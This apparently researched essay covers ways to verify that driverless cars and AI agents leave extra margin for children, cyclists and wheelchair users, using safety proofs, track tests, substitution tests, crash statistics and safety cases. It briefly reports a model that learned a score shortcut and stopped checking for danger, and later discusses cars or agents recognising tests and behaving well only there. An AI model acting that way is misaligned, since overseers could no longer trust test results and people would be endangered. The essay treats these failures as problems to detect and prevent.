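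Fable 5 was less helpful when the models played the whole game themselves. It checked its partner's options in 55.6 per cent of episodes when checking carried no penalty, but in only 5.6 per cent when the penalty was 0.15. A considerate choice in one setting is therefore weak evidence that a model will be considerate in another. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026) found that attention to others became more common across 120 agent runs as difficulties accumulated, but it recorded only whether such behaviour appeared, not whether it was appropriate.

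Rewarding an agent for the outcome for others can also teach it a shortcut that fails when conditions change. Malenfant used an optimiser to rewrite the models' instructions to raise the game's score, which depended mostly on team success. With Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, but the share of cases in which the model checked for danger fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. In the training games, the option that looked most valuable was always unsafe, so the model could avoid it without checking. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant removed that pattern, and to zero when the least valuable option became unsafe instead.

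## How could anyone verify that the margin is there?

Suppose an operator claims that its driverless cars give children extra margin beside parked vehicles. The claim has four parts, and each needs different evidence. The operator must have a stated rule, such as a top speed of 10 km/h past parked vehicles outside a school at drop-off time. The car must recognise children, or at least places where they are likely to be. It must then follow the rule, and fewer children must get hurt as a result.

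Success with one part doesn't guarantee success with the others. Waymo's cars had a rule about stopped school buses, but some drove past them, even after the company had reported the fault as fixed. An operator could also follow its rule perfectly and prevent no injuries because the speed in the rule was too high. Small gaps add up. If a car recognises 90 per cent of children in time and follows the rule for 95 per cent of those, about one child in seven gets no extra margin.

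| Part of the claim | Evidence for it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A stated rule | Published limits, with a proof that they prevent certain collisions | The proof assumes that people move in certain ways |
| Recognition | Detection tests with children, wheelchair users and others | Test images or dummies may differ from real people |
| Behaviour | Track tests, substitution tests, records of distance and speed | The car may drive differently outside the test |
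| Fewer injuries | Injury counts compared with a benchmark | Small groups have too few injuries to count |

### Proving that a distance is enough

A mathematical proof can show that a car that follows a rule will never cause certain kinds of collision. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed the best-known set of such rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, wanted to turn the legal duty of reasonable care into distances a computer can check.

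For a car travelling at speed v behind another road user travelling at speed u, the smallest safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B.

Here ρ is the car's response time and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The car then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the road user in front brakes at a rate of at most B. The formula takes the distance the car needs to stop and subtracts the distance the road user in front covers while stopping.

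For a car doing 50 km/h behind a cyclist doing 18 km/h, the safe distance is 27.3 m, given a response time of half a second, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 6 m/s². Whenever the gap falls below the safe distance, the car must start braking within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again. The proof shows that no collision can happen between one safe moment and the next. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof of the rules for following another vehicle, and a method for turning the proved model into code without losing the guarantee.

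This evidence doesn't require millions of miles of driving, and it remains valid after a software update as long as the new version still obeys the rule. But it depends on B. If the cyclist's front wheel drops into a pothole, the bicycle may stop almost at once, much faster than 6 m/s². The car then has about 2 m too little room and can hit the cyclist at 16 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails if the party in front brakes harder than assumed. They want regulators to set the values, because a very high B would make cars keep impractically long gaps.

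### What the proof assumes about a child

For someone standing on a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a response time of half a second and a top rate of 2 m/s² for both speeding up and slowing down. The person could then move 25 cm before responding and another 25 cm while stopping, so the car must be able to stop more than 50 cm from where the person was standing.

This calculation assumes that the pedestrian notices the car and stops, which a four-year-old chasing a ball may not do. A child who speeds up at the same rate to 2.5 m/s and keeps running covers about 2.7 m before a car with a half-second response and firm brakes can stop from 30 km/h. With a margin of 50 cm, avoiding a collision therefore depends mostly on the weaker party. For a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a distance of about 15 m, but its own formula gives about 5 m with the same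 values, so such numbers are worth recalculating before use.

RSS requires a car to avoid a crash that someone else has caused, if it can do so without causing another. It also gives pedestrians priority on residential streets. However, the 2017 paper allows the car to assume that a child hidden behind a parked vehicle will not step out. Even a system proved to follow every RSS rule could therefore hit that child.

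*On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023) reports that a later Mobileye document is stricter. Under that document, the car is cleared of responsibility only if it stops accelerating once the pedestrian is visible and then averages a lower speed than the pedestrian until the impact. Graubohm and colleagues calculate that this may require driving below 10 km/h beside parked vehicles, and they find the RSS documents contradictory on this requirement. They also object that RSS mainly establishes who is not responsible, whereas a safety argument has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The Swedish formula for Vision Zero would also require a designer to plan for the child's mistake, whoever was responsible for it.

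Their simulation shows how much depends on the assumptions. A car passed three parked camper vans with only 32.5 cm to spare and had to be able to stop for anyone who might walk out from between them. They assumed a pedestrian speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of one second and braking at 6.5 m/s². The car's calculated speed limit dropped as low as 0.46 m/s, and it took 29 seconds to cover a stretch that would otherwise have taken 17. When they instead assumed sprinting pedestrians, slow reactions and black ice, the limit fell to 0.006 m/s and the trip took 76 seconds.

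Both versions of the car can stop in time if their assumptions hold, but the first can still hit a running child. Graubohm and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't make this choice alone. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) explains that under the engineering standard IEEE 2846, developers are already supposed to set "reasonably foreseeable" upper limits on other road users' speed and acceleration. Operators could publish those limits separately for adults, children and cyclists, so that anyone could check whether the proof covers a running child.

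### Everywhere a person could be

Another method uses reachable sets. A person's reachable set contains every position they could occupy after a given time, within assumed limits on their movement. If an adult can move at up to 1.6 m/s, the set after two seconds is a circle with a radius of 3.2 m. For a child who can run at up to 10 km/h (2.8 m/s), the radius is 5.6 m and the area is three times as large. A planned path is safe if the car never enters an area where somebody could be at that moment. *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) notes that the computer must finish this check before its next control decision, typically within 10 to 100 milliseconds.

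The check works even if nobody understands how the planner chose the path. *SanDRA* (2025) applies it to driving decisions made by a language model. The paper uses the full set of possible positions to rule out collisions, and the most likely path to account for how the car and other traffic affect each other.

*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) gives an example in which two automated cars approach a pedestrian at a zebra crossing, and the conventional reachable set is so large that neither car can proceed. The paper proposes learning narrower sets from recordings of pedestrians who were behaving in a similar way. Narrower sets make the cars more useful, but they could weaken the guarantee for people who rarely appear in the recordings. For example, a wheelchair user who rolls backwards down a ramp may leave a set learned almost entirely from walkers.

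### A child dummy at walking pace

Track tests check whether a real car detects a person and brakes. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe their star ratings, runs the best-known ones. In its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), a child dummy comes out from behind parked vehicles while the car approaches at 10 to 60 km/h, by day and by night. Adult dummies cross the road, walk along it ahead of the car, or cross a side road as the car turns into it. Cyclist dummies cross at 10 to 20 km/h, in one case from behind an obstruction. In the crossing tests, a car scores best if it stops in time and gets partial credit if it slows down before hitting the dummy.

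The protocol describes the child as running, but the dummy moves at 5 km/h, and Graubohm and colleagues point out that even young children can run twice as fast. Suppose a car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² passes 1.5 m from a parked van. It can always stop for a child moving at 5 km/h if it drives no faster than about 20 km/h, but for a child moving at 10 km/h the limit drops to 6 km/h.

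Test laboratories may also vary the conditions, for example by changing the starting point or adding clutter to the background. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) specifies one variation that raises a pedestrian's speed from 5 to 8 km/h. A car passes this variation if its result is not in the worst band. The laboratory picks one variation at random for each scenario, so many cars will never be tested with the faster pedestrian.

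Carmakers predict how their car will do at each combination of speed and impact point, and the laboratory checks a random few, usually three from the standard range of a scenario and two from the extended range. This makes cheating harder but not impossible. Suppose a scenario has 18 combinations and the maker exaggerates three of them. Three random checks would miss all three exaggerations 56 per cent of the time. A maker that did the same in five scenarios would go undetected in all five only 5 per cent of the time.

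These tests cover emergency braking, so they provide little evidence about the margin a car keeps beforehand. The laboratory brings the car to a set speed and times the dummy so that the two would collide if the car didn't brake. A driverless car that slows down as soon as it sees the parked vehicles would spoil the timing. A test of its margin would have to record and reward that early slowing.

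The tests also cover few kinds of people. The protocol defines dummies for an adult pedestrian, a child, an adult cyclist and a motorcyclist, but none for a wheelchair user. A manufacturer can earn points for recognising people with a different shape, colour or accessories by submitting its own data from real driving, but no track test checks that claim.

A pedestrian's clothing can affect whether a car detects them. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American motoring organisation AAA, reports that cars avoided a pedestrian dummy in 60 per cent of night tests, up from none in similar tests in 2019. When the dummy wore high-visibility clothing at night, some cars did better and others failed to detect it at all. A road worker who wears such clothing for safety may therefore be in more danger from some cars.

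Simulation is cheaper and can include dangerous events, but its settings can determine the result. *A Configurable Simulation Framework for Safety Assessment of Vulnerable Road Users* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated car travelling at 15 m/s that hit a crossing pedestrian. The car could see only 20 m ahead, while its two-second rule required 30 m. With a perfect radio warning, it slowed about a second earlier and avoided the collision. The simulated pedestrian was a point that followed a fixed path, so the test couldn't include someone who hesitates or turns back.

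A simulator that was accurate for one version of the driving software may be inaccurate for the next. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine an update that very occasionally makes the car do something odd, which confuses human drivers and leads to a crash. If the old software never did this, nobody had a reason to model how drivers would react.

### Changing only the person

A substitution test repeats one situation and changes only who the other party is. For example, an adult dummy crosses in front of the car, and then a child dummy crosses at the same speed from the same place. Any consistent difference in how the car drives is due to that change.

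The tester first has to decide what difference to expect. *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) sets out a strict fairness rule, under which the car must drive identically when only a pedestrian's age, gender, skin tone or height changes. Such a rule is right for skin tone. For age it would fail a car that gave a child more room than an adult, and pass one that gave both too little. A test for extra margin needs a one-sided rule with a minimum:

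m(child) ≥ m(adult) ≥ m₀,

where m is the measured margin and m₀ is the least that anyone should get. A car that gives every pedestrian the margin a child needs would also pass.

*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) uses one-sided rules of this kind in simulation. Under one rule, a car should slow down if a pedestrian appears at the roadside. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a similar test with real camera frames, in which researchers change a pedestrian or the lighting and measure how the planned path changes. The direction of the change matters because a lower overall score could mean that the car became either more or less cautious.

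Substitution can also reveal bias in the decision to give way. Human drivers are known to yield differently depending on a pedestrian's race and gender, so *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) presents a benchmark that uses substitution to test language models, with and without vision, for similar bias.

Altering images introduces errors. In *AutoMT* (2025), people rated 118 altered driving scenes, and 64.5 per cent of the scenes scored better than neutral for consistency with the original. Some looked blurred or unnaturally smooth. A car might brake because of a strange patch in the image rather than the child. To check for this, testers can use the same software to replace one adult with another. If the driving also changes in that test, the editing is part of the cause.

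Comparing groups in ordinary photographs gives weaker evidence. Li and colleagues found that detectors missed children more often than adults, but the photographs showed different people in different places, so distance or background could explain some of the gap. Their estimate of the skin-tone gap fell from about 7.5 percentage points in the first version of the study to 0.44 in a later one. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) examines whether gaps between groups remain when pedestrians have the same height in the image.

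A modest number of runs with physical dummies is enough to detect a difference in margin. Suppose a car's passing distance varies by about 15 cm from run to run (one standard deviation). After 20 passes of an adult dummy and 20 of a dummy in a wheelchair, a 20 cm difference between the average distances would be about four times its standard error, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Testers should then repeat the runs with realistic movement, since wheelchair users also move differently from walkers.

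The same method works for robots. A laboratory can send a delivery robot towards a person on foot and then towards a mobility scooter, and measure how far away the robot is each time when it starts to clear the path. To test a robot arm, the laboratory can replace a standing adult dummy with a seated one and measure the force on the face as well as the chest.

Software agents are the easiest to test because their situations can be copied exactly. A regulator could have a property company's agent negotiate the same lease many times, changing only whether the tenant mentions having nowhere else to go. If rents vary by about $40 between repeated negotiations, 250 runs of each version give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a $10 difference. The regulator could also swap a strong tenant's assistant for a weak one, or plant a misplaced decimal point and see whether the company's agent points it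 out. In markets with real people, random assignment allows the same kind of comparison, as in Anthropic's Project Deal.

### Seven injury crashes, and less than one

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2017 that counting crashes could never establish safety, because it would take far too many miles. For pedestrians as a whole, Waymo has now driven enough. If injury crashes happen independently and λ is the number expected, the probability of seeing exactly k of them is

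P(k) = e^(−λ)λ^k/k!.

Waymo counted 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians. The exact 95 per cent interval for the true expected number is about 2.8 to 14.4, far below the 93 expected from human drivers. If the true number were below 2.8, the chance of seeing 7 or more crashes would be less than 2.5 per cent, as would the chance of seeing 7 or fewer if it were above 14.4. If 93 is right, the reduction is between about 85 and 97 per cent, a range that allows for chance but not for errors in the benchmark.

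Crash data are less informative about a small group. Suppose, for illustration, that wheelchair users account for 1 per cent of the expected pedestrian injury crashes. Human drivers would then have had 0.93 such crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars were no safer for wheelchair users than human drivers, there would still be a 39 per cent chance of seeing none. Even if they were twice as dangerous, the chance would be 16 per cent.

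To show at the usual 5 per cent level that the cars are safer, a fleet with no crashes in the group must drive until e^(−λ) falls to 0.05, where λ is the number of such crashes expected from human drivers over the same distance. λ reaches the required value of about 3 after 271.3 million × 3/0.93 miles, or about 875 million. The table repeats the calculation for other shares, all of them invented.

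| Group's share of expected crashes | Expected in 271.3 million miles | Chance of none if the cars are no safer | Crash-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.3 | under 0.1% | 87 million |
| 5% | 4.7 | 1% | 175 million |
| 1% | 0.93 | 39% | 875 million |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 91% | 8.7 billion |

Waymo's fleet was driving two million miles a week in late 2025, and at that pace 875 million miles would take more than eight years. The fleet is growing, so it will reach that total sooner. But a single crash in the group would raise the requirement to about 1.4 billion miles, and one could easily happen even if the cars were very safe. If the benchmark is the lower figure of about 23 expected pedestrian crashes, based on the insurance institute's rates, the requirement is about 3.5 billion miles even without a crash.

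The software would also change many times over those years. An update could make the cars worse at recognising wheelchairs, and the crash-free miles from earlier versions would hide it. Injury counts would reveal the fault only after people had been hurt.

Behaviour provides evidence much sooner than injury counts do. If a fleet drives two million miles a week and passes one wheelchair user every 1,000 miles, another invented figure, it has 2,000 encounters a week. It can record its speed and distance in each one, whether or not anything goes wrong. For small groups, behavioural evidence has to come first, and injury counts can confirm years later that the margin was large enough.

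### Distance and speed on ordinary streets

Driverless cars already record where the people around them are, so an operator can measure how close each car came to each pedestrian or cyclist and how fast it was going. Both measurements are necessary because a car that passes a cyclist half a metre further away but 20 km/h faster may have increased the danger, yet it would score better on a target for distance alone.

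The share of passes that break the stated rule is a better measure than the average distance, which can hide the worst passes. Two fleets might both pass cyclists at 1.8 m on average, even though one always leaves between 1.6 and 2 m and the other leaves less than 1 m one time in twenty. If none of 300 passes breaks the rule, the true share is probably below 1 per cent, provided the passes come from many places and involve many different people.

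The 2023 crash in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian suggests another measure. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) warns that a car should not accelerate towards someone in its path, even if its software is confident that they will move away. If the prediction is wrong, the car has less time to react. An operator could count how often its cars accelerate towards people in this way, including the times when the person moved away and nobody noticed a problem.

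Measuring by group raises the privacy problem again, but operators can avoid much of it if they sort encounters by what people did, such as crossing slowly or stopping halfway. To supply the remaining data, volunteers such as wheelchair users and parents with children could agree to cross in front of driverless cars at known times, with safe spacing, and researchers could look up only those encounters.

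Outsiders can check some of this without a company's permission. A city can measure passing speeds with roadside cameras, and a cyclist can carry a sensor that records how close vehicles come. They can also use these measurements to check the company's own figures.

### Passing the test without keeping the margin

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A driverless car could similarly recognize a test track by its familiar dummies and empty road, and keep a safety margin only there.

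Cheating can be unintentional. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that developers can fit a system so closely to its test scenarios that success no longer predicts how it will handle similar situations. A car trained on thousands of runs with the standard child dummy may recognise the dummy better than it recognises children. Software agents may also notice signs of a test, such as a tenant with a placeholder name who asks for exactly $1,000 a month, and bargain more gently than usual.

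Testers can keep some scenarios secret and change them every year. They can also test the agent where it normally works, using paired test customers on the live rental site or an unannounced crossing on a public street. The most useful check is to compare test results with field records from similar situations. If a car passes dummies at 15 km/h but real pedestrians at 25 km/h, its test result doesn't show what margin people get, whatever the reason for the difference.

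### Safety cases, and who gets to check them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It explains how the results of separate tests together support that conclusion. For the cars outside the school, it would start with the 10 km/h rule and the assumed speed of a child, then present the recognition tests, the share of drives in which the cars followed the rule, and the plan for monitoring injuries. Waymo says it uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are ready, and uses its crash data as a check afterwards.

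The company that writes a safety case wants it to succeed, and the case is often weakest in situations that developers considered too unlikely to include. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* argues that developers' judgement of which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. An independent reviewer should therefore be free to add scenarios. People from the groups concerned can help choose them, because a mobility scooter rider, for example, knows which kerbs and manoeuvres cause trouble.

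A good safety case also specifies in advance which results would prove it wrong. The operator might commit to withdrawing an update if the car exceeded its rule's speed limit on more than one in 1,000 passes near a school. Without such a commitment, the operator can explain away each bad result. It should also repeat the recognition and substitution tests after every update that affects how the car detects people or plans around them.

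Reviewers are limited by the data they get. Waymo lets anyone download a list that links its published counts to the crash reports held by the federal regulator, so outsiders can recalculate the totals. But the list doesn't show how closely the cars pass cyclists or how often they speed up towards someone crossing. To check a bargaining agent's conduct at that level, reviewers would need the company's instructions and the full set of negotiations, neither of which a tenant ever sees.

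Publishing all this would expose personal details about passers-by and tenants, and probably some trade secrets. A workable arrangement would let accredited reviewers run their own searches on the company's systems and publish totals without personal details. The company could correct factual errors and remove confidential details, but it couldn't choose which encounters the reviewers saw or block an unfavourable result.
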